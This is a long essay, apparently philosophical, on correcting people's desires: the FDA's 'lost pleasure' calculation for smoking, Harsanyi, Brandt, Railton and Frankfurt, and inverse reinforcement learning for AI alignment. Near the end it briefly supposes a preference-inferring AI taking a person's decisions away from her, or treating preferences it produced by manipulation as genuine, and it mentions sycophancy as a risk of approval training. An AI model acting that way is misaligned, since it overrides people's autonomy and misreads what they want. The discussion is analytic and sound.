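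The FDA took the fraction of one half from the economist David Cutler and described it as the result of a very simple linear model. The framework Levy and colleagues recommend shows when one half is right. Suppose each pack does $10 worth of harm to a smoker's health, and she ignores this completely. She buys every pack whose pleasure is worth at least its price to her. If a warning makes her take the full $10 into account, she will give up the packs whose pleasure exceeds their price by less than $10. Giving up a pack that was barely worth its price leaves her nearly $10 better off, while giving up one that was worth almost $10 more than its price leaves her only slightly better off. If the packs are spread evenly between these extremes, she gains an average of $5 for each pack she gives up, which is half the health benefit.

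Now suppose that she already took $8 of the harm into account. The warning makes her give up only packs that were worth between $8 and $10 more than their price, so she gains $1 a pack and the FDA should subtract 90%. In general, if she overvalues each pack by *b* and each pack does *s* of harm, a warning that exactly corrects her mistake requires subtracting

1 − *b*/2*s*

of the health benefit. A weaker warning would require subtracting less, because she would give up only the packs that were worst for her.

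In this model, the 50% figure is correct for a smoker who pays no attention to her health, although some people who commented on the proposal objected that it assumed perfectly rational smokers. A rational and informed smoker would lose more in pleasure than she gained in health, because any pack she gave up because of a tax was worth more to her than its price and harm combined. For the subtraction to be zero when we fully correct a smoker's mistake, she would have to overvalue each pack by $20, which would mean she was wrong about the pleasure as well as the harm.

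Some critics believe that she is. UCSF (2014) summarises an evaluation by a group of economists who thought that the vast majority of smokers probably don't find smoking pleasurable. This may be right about many smokers if nicotine can make people want cigarettes without liking them. The FDA replied that virtually all economic studies of smoking assume that smokers enjoy it (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Pricing pleasure at FDA*). This reply is weak because the critics were challenging that assumption.

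If we count the whole health benefit of quitting, we have to subtract whatever pleasure the smoker gives up. This makes another criticism, reported in HuffPost's *For Policy Discouraging Smoking, FDA Defies Common Sense in Weighing 'Lost Pleasure'*, less convincing. The critics argued that smokers who quit because of the warnings are better off by their own judgement, so their lost pleasure should not count as a loss. But someone who sells a much-loved piano to pay for an operation is also better off by her own judgement, even though losing the piano is a real loss. Levy and colleagues avoid the subtraction by estimating the net gain directly.

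The FDA changed its calculation several times:

| Year | Rule | Share of smokers' health benefit subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Restrictions on sales to minors | None |
| 2010 | Graphic warnings, proposed | 50% |
| 2011 | Graphic warnings, final | 10% to 93% |
| 2014 | Regulation of cigars and e-cigarettes, proposed | 67% to 84% |
| 2016 | Regulation of cigars and e-cigarettes, final | No estimate |
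| 2020 | New cigarette warnings, final | No estimate |

In 1995 the FDA subtracted nothing because the restrictions didn't apply to adults. For the final rule of 2011, it also tried to infer the net benefit of quitting from what smokers will pay for programmes that help them quit. According to Levy and colleagues, the benefits estimated this way were smaller than the FDA's highest estimate of the rule's costs. A court blocked the rule's warnings in 2012 because the FDA hadn't shown that they would reduce smoking.

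Since 2016 the FDA has sometimes calculated only how large the benefits of a rule must be to justify its costs. FDA's *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020) calculates that the information on each pack must be worth about one cent. This is a sensible way to approve a cheap rule. It would not help with an expensive one, such as a ban on cigarettes, where the decision might depend on how much pleasure smokers would lose.

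To estimate *b*, economists need to know what the smoker's demand would be if she made no mistakes. Gruber and Kőszegi use her long-run preferences, and Bernheim and Rangel use the preferences she has in a "cold" state, when nothing nearby triggers a craving. Cutler and his colleagues use the demand of other people, who they assume are rational and informed. These methods can give different answers, and economists can't tell from sales records which one to use.

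### Five corrections

Philosophers have proposed more general ways to correct desires. John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy makes an individual's own wants the test of what is good for him. Harsanyi meant a person's *true preferences* rather than his actual ones. These are the preferences he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

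Many smokers are wrong about some relevant facts. The FDA (2011) cites a study in which smokers aged 50 to 65 underestimated their chance of dying within ten years, and Levy and colleagues note that smokers may underestimate how hard it is to quit. But Levy and colleagues also conclude that most people know the main health risks, and some research suggests that smokers overestimate them. If the woman knows the facts and has thought about them carefully, her true preference depends on her state of mind. Harsanyi's definition favours quitting if a calm evening is the right time to choose, but the facts about tobacco don't show that it is.

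Richard Brandt (1979) proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person vividly imagines the relevant facts, repeatedly and at appropriate times. He counted any desire that survives this as rational. Imagining lung disease might put the woman off cigarettes. But a craving caused by nicotine withdrawal may well survive, and Brandt would then have to count it as rational. Her desire to quit will probably survive too, so the procedure may leave her with the conflict she started with.

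Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, which are easier to digest. What the informed person would want for herself can be a poor guide, because her needs may differ from those of her actual self. For example, a smoker may need a leaflet about nicotine that her fully informed self would have no use for. An informed adviser who doesn't feel the craving would probably tell the smoker to quit, and would take her craving into account by recommending patches or waiting for a quieter month.

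Harry Frankfurt (1971) contrasted an unwilling addict with a willing one. Both crave the drug, but the unwilling addict wants some other desire to determine what he does, while the willing addict is happy to act on his craving. Frankfurt also described a *wanton*, who has cravings but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, and he didn't claim that a second-order desire reveals a person's good. Still, correcting the woman's desires by her second-order desires fits her complaint better than any amount of medical information would, because she already knows about her craving and doesn't want to act on it.

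Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues show that Thaler and Sunstein explain this in terms of what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The woman would presumably quit if she had complete self-control. But self-control means acting on one's resolution despite temptation, so we have to know which of her desires is the resolution. A teenager who resolves to smoke at a party but loses his nerve also lacks self-control.

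The corrections differ more clearly when applied to other smokers. A 19-year-old enjoys smoking and is happy to be a smoker because he is sure he can stop at 25. Nothing is wrong with his desire under Frankfurt's distinction, but Harsanyi and Railton can say that he is wrong about how easily he will stop. The reverse case is the woman from the sect who wishes she didn't love dancing. Her wish takes priority under Frankfurt's distinction, but a better-informed adviser might not side with it. None of the corrections gives a reason to fault an 86-year-old who knows what smoking does, enjoys her three cigarettes a day and has no wish to live to 100 without them, and many doctors wouldn't fault her either.

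### Counting blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined a person's good by the plan of life she would choose with careful deliberation and full knowledge of the relevant facts. He imagined an intelligent person who earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He wrote that we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes her avoid people. But if her nature really is to enjoy only this, and nobody can feasibly change it, then her desire has no mistake to correct, and his definition implies that counting grass is good for her.

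Rawls also believed that people generally get more enjoyment from activities that use more of their abilities. He called this the Aristotelian Principle and treated it as a psychological tendency. It explains why we rarely meet anyone like the grass counter, but it doesn't show that she is mistaken, just as a general liking for sweet food doesn't show that someone who prefers olives is mistaken.

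Some readers think this case refutes every informed-desire theory. Others suspect that we can't help imagining her as lonely, and that we pity her for that. We can try to remove the loneliness by imagining that she has friends who sometimes come along to help. Her life then seems more odd than bad. If a life spent cataloguing beetles still seems better, this is probably because the cataloguer learns something about the world. That explanation relies on the value of knowledge, which is a standard item on the rival theory's list of goods.

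### Desires that fit the cage

Informed-desire theories face a different problem when people want little because they have had little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called a preference *adaptive* if it changes, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

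Amartya Sen argued that adaptation makes both happiness and desire poor measures of how people's lives are going. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Martha Nussbaum (2000) described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Only men there could move on to better-paid work moulding bricks, but Jayamma didn't complain because she thought that was how things were.

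Full information can correct some desires like these. If Jayamma learned that women elsewhere mould bricks for better pay, she might start to want the job. But she already knew what the men earned, and after a lifetime of modest expectations, she may not want more however much she learns. Railton's adviser would have Jayamma's temperament, so the adviser might still recommend patience. On Frankfurt's account, if Jayamma is wholeheartedly content, she has no conflict between desires that we could resolve in favour of the better one.

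Elster's account of how such preferences form doesn't settle which of them are bad. A climber who loses a leg may gradually stop wanting to climb and come to love singing in a choir. His desires have adapted to his constraints without his noticing, but few people would call this a mistake. The natural way to distinguish him from Jayamma is to say that she is missing something she is entitled to, or that matters more. Nussbaum says this and lists capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health and control over one's environment. Sen also judges lives by what people are able to do and be, though he declined to endorse a fixed list. Both have largely stopped using desire as the standard.

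Outsiders can also mistake a constraint for an adapted desire. A woman who stays in a badly paid job may want a better one as much as anyone does, but know that she would lose this one if she complained. Her acceptance then reflects her options, and we would need to see whether she'd take a better job before concluding that her desires have shrunk.

### The informed bully

Some people want to hurt others and know exactly what they are doing. A man might send anonymous letters to bereaved parents, saying that their children's deaths were their fault. Brandt's procedure might remove this desire in someone who had never thought about how the parents feel, but this man thinks about it constantly and enjoys sending the letters more because of it. He doesn't want to change, and he is careful enough that nobody will catch him.

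Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy and malice, when adding up people's preferences to decide what society should do. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This is a good moral reason to give the man's pleasure no weight in public policy, but it doesn't show that he lacks information or has reasoned badly. It also doesn't establish whether the letters are good *for him*. A defender of informed-desire theories can accept that they are and still condemn them, as with Caligula's torture.

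### Is there an inner chooser to recover?

When we make these corrections, we assume that removing a person's mistakes will leave a definite preference. Infante and colleagues call the search for it *preference purification*. They think that behavioural economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have no evidence of such an agent.

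People's choices can be inconsistent without showing which option is the mistake. In a 1990 experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. It's hard to see how the difference in wording could justify doubling the price, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, whatever time of day they would eat it. The fact that people choose an apple after lunch doesn't show that it's the rational choice.

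Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe in a cafeteria, a setting they borrow from Thaler and Sunstein. Joe takes the cake if it is at the front of the counter and the fruit if the fruit is at the front. The manager wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's real preference, so she asks what he would choose if he made no errors. To answer her, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his arteries, but these facts may not settle which food is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it.

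One reply, which Infante and colleagues accept for the sake of argument, is that position ought to be irrelevant, so a rational person can't think the cake better because it is at the front. But SuperReasoner doesn't think that. He has no settled preference between the two, and he has to eat something. We could insist that a rational person must always have a complete ranking, but then SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference arbitrarily, and the manager would learn nothing about Joe from it.

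Another reply is that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and that the inner chooser is the slow one. Infante and colleagues answer that the slow system probably evolved later, to support the fast one, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

People do sometimes purify their own preferences. Leonard Savage tried the following gambles, which come from the French economist Maurice Allais. We can describe each one as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

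| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred A to B and D to C, as many people do. Then he noticed that tickets 12–100 make no difference within either pair, and that on the other eleven tickets A is the same as C and B is the same as D. By his own theory, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. He thought about those eleven tickets alone, found that he would rather have the certain $500,000, and changed his mind about C and D, feeling that he had corrected an error.

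Perhaps he had, but his theory required only that the two preferences agree. Someone else could restore consistency by switching from A to B. An observer who knew only Savage's first answers could not have worked out which preference he would change, and a person who doesn't accept his theory may see no need to change either.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as when a customer who wants to save money picks the more expensive of two companies' tariffs for identical electricity. They also accept that economists may adjust inconsistent preferences to fit a model, as a doctor might when choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers conflict. They object only when the economist claims to have discovered what the person really wanted.

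Sunstein replied to Sugden in 2018 by distinguishing three kinds of case. Some people have a clear goal and need help to reach it, like drivers using satellite navigation. Others know they have a self-control problem. In the third kind of case, people would be content with whichever option a policy steered them towards, and Sunstein conceded that "as judged by themselves" doesn't then identify a single best policy. Joe seems to belong in this third group, but the smoker doesn't. We don't need to imagine a SuperReasoner to identify her desire to quit, because she has told her doctor about it. Infante and colleagues themselves say that models with two competing systems are perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

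Even so, the snack experiment should make us careful about trusting the smoker's desire to quit. If she talks to her doctor just after a cigarette, she may underestimate how much she would miss smoking, much as people who have just had lunch may underestimate how much they will want a chocolate bar. Her desire deserves more trust if she still has it during a craving, or if people like her who have gone a year without smoking are glad they quit.

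### What counts as full information?

Hocutt argued that nobody has an objective test of what is worthy of desire. Informed-desire theories provide one for desires that rest on false beliefs. If a 19-year-old smoker is sure that he will stop at 25, we can find out how many 19-year-old smokers manage this, and tell him. If he loses interest in cigarettes when he learns the figure, he was making a mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of smoking.

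It is hard to decide which effects of information count as corrections. Allan Gibbard (1990) pointed out that vividly imagining what is going on inside other people's bodies could ruin your appetite for dinner with them. The facts are true and can change what you want, but you aren't making a mistake by enjoying the meal. Excluding them as irrelevant doesn't solve the problem. They do affect the desire, so "irrelevant" must mean that they *ought* not to affect it, and the test was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

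The other conditions raise the same problem. "Complete self-control" requires a view about which desires are temptations, and "the state of mind most conducive to rational choice" requires a view about what rational choice is. The economists' parameter *b* depends on similar judgments. Two economists with identical data on cigarette sales could disagree about how much pleasure to subtract because they disagree about whether the smoker's plans or her purchases better show what she wants.

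So full information is an objective test for ignorance, but informed-desire theories also rely on a prior view of what counts as an error. This doesn't make their verdicts arbitrary. Nearly everybody agrees that a drunk man's wish to drive is a worse guide to his good than his wish the next morning, and they can use that agreement to argue about harder cases. With the smoker, we can also take the standard from her. She has thought for years that her craving is a mistake, and she would say so even if she gave in to it. The grass counter and the man who writes the letters have no such complaint about their own desires, so a critic who thinks those desires are wrong has to supply the standard himself.

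## Inferring a person's goals from their actions by machine

The smoker has told her doctor that she wants to quit. A computer program that observes people often has only a record of what they did and what else they could have done, without a statement like hers. Some AI researchers try to infer people's goals from such records.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It is harder for driving because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, somebody would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement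 learning starts with what someone does and the options they had, and looks for a reward function that their behaviour would maximise. A self-driving car could then learn from good drivers how much weight to give each consideration.

Economists had been doing something similar for years, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One group inferred Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold under a very high tax, then calculated that Denmark could make most citizens better off, judged by those inferred preferences, by taxing new cars less and petrol more. Programmers usually want to train a machine rather than evaluate a policy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

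### Why many reward functions fit

Suppose a man walks home along the river every day, although the high street is just as short. A reward of 1 for the river and 0 for the high street explains this, and so does a reward of 100 for the river. So does a reward of 5 for each, because the river then gets him as much as the high street would. For the same reason, a constant reward function fits any behaviour.

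Ng and Russell's mathematics has the same consequence. They proved that always taking action 1 is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward in each state, *P*ₐ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ discounts future rewards. The expression (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the man can expect from each state if he keeps taking action 1. The first bracket compares the states that the two actions lead to. If every state has the same reward, every state has the same total, so the comparison gives zero and the condition holds.

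Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, with a limit on how large rewards can be. They also preferred small rewards confined to a few states. These rules exclude indifference, which is sensible if the aim is to build a robot that walks by the river. But they would also exclude it for a man who was indifferent and walked there out of habit, so they add no evidence about what he wants.

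### Imperfect choosers

People don't always choose the option they would rank highest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to allow for this, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(*b* × its reward), where *b* measures how reliably she chooses options with higher reward. If *b* is 0, she chooses at random, and as *b* grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

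Economists often use the same formula but interpret it differently. According to Rawat and Rust, they assume that the person always chooses the best option, for reasons the observer can only partly see. If a choice looks like a mistake, they attribute it to a reason the observer can't see, whereas the other model treats it as an actual mistake.

With two options, the probability of choosing A is

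1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × *d*)),

where *d* is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Suppose a woman chooses A over B 73% of the time. This fits whenever *b* × *d* = 1:

| *b* | Value of A to her, compared with B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better by 1 | She prefers A and sometimes slips |
| 2 | Better by 0.5 | She prefers A by less but chooses more reliably |
| −1 | Worse by 1 | She prefers B and usually picks the option she likes less |

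Watching her make this choice another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but it would not separate *b* from *d*. Adding options C and D wouldn't help either, because doubling *b* and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wrong guess about someone's reliability as a rescaling of their rewards. Such a mistake is harmless if we only want to know how she ranks things, but it matters if we have to weigh her gain against someone else's. Believing the third row is never harmless, because it would lead a helper to give her B.

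Programmers exclude the third row by requiring *b* to be positive, and they often choose its value in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used simulated grid worlds to test the effect of choosing the wrong value, and found that slightly underestimating a person's reliability seems better than overestimating it.

Even with the right *b*, the formula treats errors as random, and large errors as rarer than small ones. But the volunteers at Herrnstein's money machine made the same costly error most of the time. A program that modeled them as planning well, apart from random errors, would have to infer that they liked the quicker hopper for its own sake.

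People may also be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a room, and concentrates so hard on not spilling it that she carries it over a laptop without noticing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own value of *b*. If the value for keeping away from laptops is close to 0, her demonstration contains almost no information about whether she cares about them. The proposed remedy is for the robot to ask her for an explanation.

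### Modelling the errors

Some researchers think a better model of human error will make behaviour usable as evidence of people's goals. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. The standard method assumes people take account of rewards at every future step. Kim and colleagues instead combined several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for the pedestrians. Their model estimates how much weight to give each planner based on the situation.

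The researchers tested both methods on episodes they had kept out of the training data. The new model's best guess about a pedestrian's next action was right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard method. For drivers, the figures were 72% and 63%.

This is good evidence that people's foresight is limited and varies with the situation, but weaker evidence about what they want. The new model inferred a reward function consistent with the standard one, so much of the improvement probably came from describing people's planning better. Kim and colleagues say that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and planning, so nobody can infer goals without assuming something about planning.

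### Why simplicity doesn't help

The proof that behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Call this π. More observation can't add anything.
2. Suppose π results from a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and blunders. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.
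3. Every reward function fits with some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. So π doesn't rule out any goals.
4. We might prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. But any explanation that fits contains enough information to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than a description of π itself.
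5. Several absurd explanations are about as short as that.
6. If a sensible explanation fits, so does one that reverses both the goals and the planner, and this takes only a few more characters to describe.

We can apply this to the woman who watches her series until two:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Enough sleep, and some television | Fairly well, but she gives the next hour too much weight |
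| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does at each moment | As badly as possible |
| Too little sleep, and no television | She aims for what she wants least, and gives the next hour too much weight |

The first explanation is the one most people would give. The next three are the absurd ones in step 5, and the last reverses the first. All five predict the same behaviour every night of her life, and a preference for simplicity favours the middle three.

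The claim that a sensible explanation is longer than these is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a sensible explanation would need. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's errors would have to include the size of each such effect. But simplicity fails even without the conjecture, since step 6 already leaves the sensible goals tied with their opposites.

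An explanation's simplicity also depends on the programming language it is written in. As Armstrong and Mindermann admit, somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, but the inventor would first need to know which explanation was sensible.

For a machine meant to help a person, the result means that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which its loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

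Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive "ought" from "is". The comparison is a little loose, because what the woman wants is presumably a fact about her, even if we can't infer it from her behaviour. But if we call her midnight choice a mistake, we are saying that she should have chosen differently given her goals, and we can't learn that from a record of her choices.

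Knowing how a person reached a decision might help reveal her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only four tens would beat, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. Because the calculations differ, someone who could read her mind could tell which goal she had. To read it from her brain, though, we would have to know which pattern of activity represents the chance of winning, and that also requires interpretation.

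### What would break the tie

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. A programmer could give such assumptions to a machine. Several candidate assumptions would exclude at least some of the absurd explanations, and each involves a judgement about what counts as a mistake.

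A programmer may assume that people choose what they want more often than not. This assumption rules out the woman who aims for what she wants least, and it is surely true of nearly everyone. But Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who always chooses whatever makes him least happy, and a machine that relied on this assumption would misread him.

Another option is to assume that goals stay the same when only the timing changes. If a woman wants at dinner to go to bed early, but at eleven wants to watch another episode, she must then be wrong at one of those times. The programmer still has to decide which one, and by making the assumption has already ruled out that she just changed her mind.

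The machine could also consider what people say afterwards, and treat her wish the next morning as evidence that she chose badly. But this assumes the critic is right to trust her morning judgement, which the defender regards as one more desire.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and attention. For example, someone who grabs the nearest loaf may be saving herself the trouble of comparing thirty. This approach gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may escape the problem with simplicity, because it involves looking for explanations in which people act rationally. It seems the most promising of these assumptions, but it depends on more thought bringing people closer to what they want, and a man who spends a month talking himself into buying a boat may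 be an exception. Armstrong and Mindermann also thought the approach would be extremely hard to apply.

Finally, researchers could study people's errors in tasks with a known goal, and assume that people make similar errors elsewhere. Chess players usually want to win, so their losing moves are usually mistakes, though a parent playing a young child may lose on purpose.

A psychologist can't test these assumptions by counting how often people make mistakes, because she can't identify a mistake without knowing what the person wants. Almost everyone would agree that a pedestrian who steps in front of a car didn't see it, but programmers will find it harder to agree about the smoker, for the same reasons that Harsanyi and Frankfurt would.

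### People who are still learning

Another kind of error is easier to handle because experience corrects it. Someone who has just joined a film service may try westerns and comedies before finding that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about her tastes while she is still discovering them, if the observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

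They first assume only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss per film, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by guessing each night that she most likes whatever she watched the night before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper limit on her own total loss.

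But the observer can't learn how much she likes the other genres. Suppose there are three genres and she watches a thriller every night. This is a no-regret strategy if thrillers are worth 1 to her and the others nothing, and also if her reward function is constant, with all three worth a third. The observer can't tell these cases apart, so any guess about her rewards must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them. In the worst case, the total error therefore grows in proportion to the number of nights.

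The observer can learn more from someone less reliable. In their second model, the viewer's estimates of her own enjoyment become accurate, but she goes on choosing according to the noisy formula. If she often watches comedies and almost never watches westerns, comedies are probably her second favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate the reward of each option from its share *p* of her choices:

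reward = (log *p* − the average of log *p* over all options) / *b* + a constant.

This gives rewards of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B for the woman who chose A 73% of the time, if *b* is 1 and we set the constant so that the rewards add up to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total error stays within a limit. The average error shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often. But the observer has to know *b*, which can't be worked out from the 73%. If *b* is 2, the same choices give 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B.

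Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also predict the noisy viewer's choice probabilities with a small total error. They acknowledge that the noisy formula isn't a realistic model of people's limited abilities.

Both guarantees depend on the assumption that experience makes people better at getting what they want. Some volunteers at the money machine used the quicker hopper more as the session went on, and an observer who assumed that they were learning would have concluded that they were coming to understand their own tastes better. The same observer would conclude that a gambler who plays the slot machine more every month is discovering what he enjoys.

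### Learning values from behaviour

A reward function scores actions without giving reasons for the scores. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to infer the values behind people's choices. They start with a list of named values for the situation. Their method uses demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action to learn how well each action serves each value, and then how much weight each person gives to each value. A person's reward for an action is the sum of how well it serves each value, weighted by how much that person cares about the value.

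Suppose one route scores 8 for speed and 2 for safety, and another scores 4 for speed and 7 for safety. A driver who gives speed a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 will take the first, which scores 6.2 to the other's 4.9. With the weights reversed, she will take the second, by 6.1 to 3.8. If the faster routes were always safer too, you couldn't tell from her choices which value she cared about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran into this problem in a route-choice simulation inspired by Shanghai's roads, where the values were correlated.

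This approach could make a machine's conclusions easier to check, because a driver can object that she cares about safety more than the machine has inferred. But it is designed for people who act mainly on their values. If a man believes in careful driving but speeds whenever he is late, the machine would infer that he doesn't value safety much. It also can't identify a value that isn't on the list.

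### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that behaviour is evidence of what people want, but they deny that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences. Many researchers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, have treated satisfying preferences as the goal. Even inferring preferences perfectly wouldn't answer Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections.

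One objection is that people don't always have a complete ranking of their options for a machine to infer. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. A utility function has to rank one above the other or rate them equal. A machine that relied on such a function might steer her towards one country before she had made up her mind.

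Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. From the fact that I preferred one film to another, a machine can't infer whether I wanted something funny or short, so it may recommend the wrong film next time. A defender of inverse reinforcement learning can fairly reply that more detailed models, such as the one with weighted values, are meant to solve this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a score for "helpful" or "novel" is too crude, because people apply such concepts by reasoning about other people's goals or about what others have already done.

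Preferences also change, sometimes because of the machine. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people a manipulative advertisement. If they buy the product, the program may infer that they really like it.

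A machine that separated people's goals from their errors could avoid this inference, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it might then do something worse. If the woman chooses badly by the standard of her own goals, the machine can get her more of what she wants by taking her decisions away from her. It may help to include her desire to run her own life in the reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination.

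Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would still need to infer things like whether you want the early train. People would also have to agree on the standards, which may be no easier than agreeing on what is worth wanting.

The two sides disagree more about how to use the evidence than about the evidence itself. If inverse reinforcement learning succeeded completely, it would reveal what a person wants once we have removed whatever we count as errors. For the man who sends cruel letters to bereaved parents, it would correctly infer that he wants them to suffer, and it would find no errors in his planning. A machine that adopted his goals would help him look up the addresses. An assistant that followed a decent standard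 for its role would refuse, but nobody could have learned that standard by studying his choices. The same standard would presumably let the assistant help Rawls's grass counter keep her tally, without settling whether the counting is worth her time.

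## Training an AI system on user approval

A company that runs a chatbot can ask users to rate its answers, so it doesn't have to infer what they want from their behaviour alone. A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up has said that she approves of it, which seems better evidence than a record of her choices. But she usually rates the answer before she has acted on it or found out whether it is true.

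### How ratings change a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that first learn to predict text from a vast amount of writing. Companies then train them to give answers that people find helpful. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

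1. The language model learns to imitate good answers to a wide range of questions.
2. People compare pairs of answers, or rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Programmers train a second program, the preference model, to predict these judgements. It can then score answers that nobody has rated.
4. The language model writes answers to new questions, and the preference model scores them.
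5. The training software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The scores act as a reward function. Companies usually combine them with other scores, such as scores for accuracy and safety, and the weight of each score affects how the finished model behaves.

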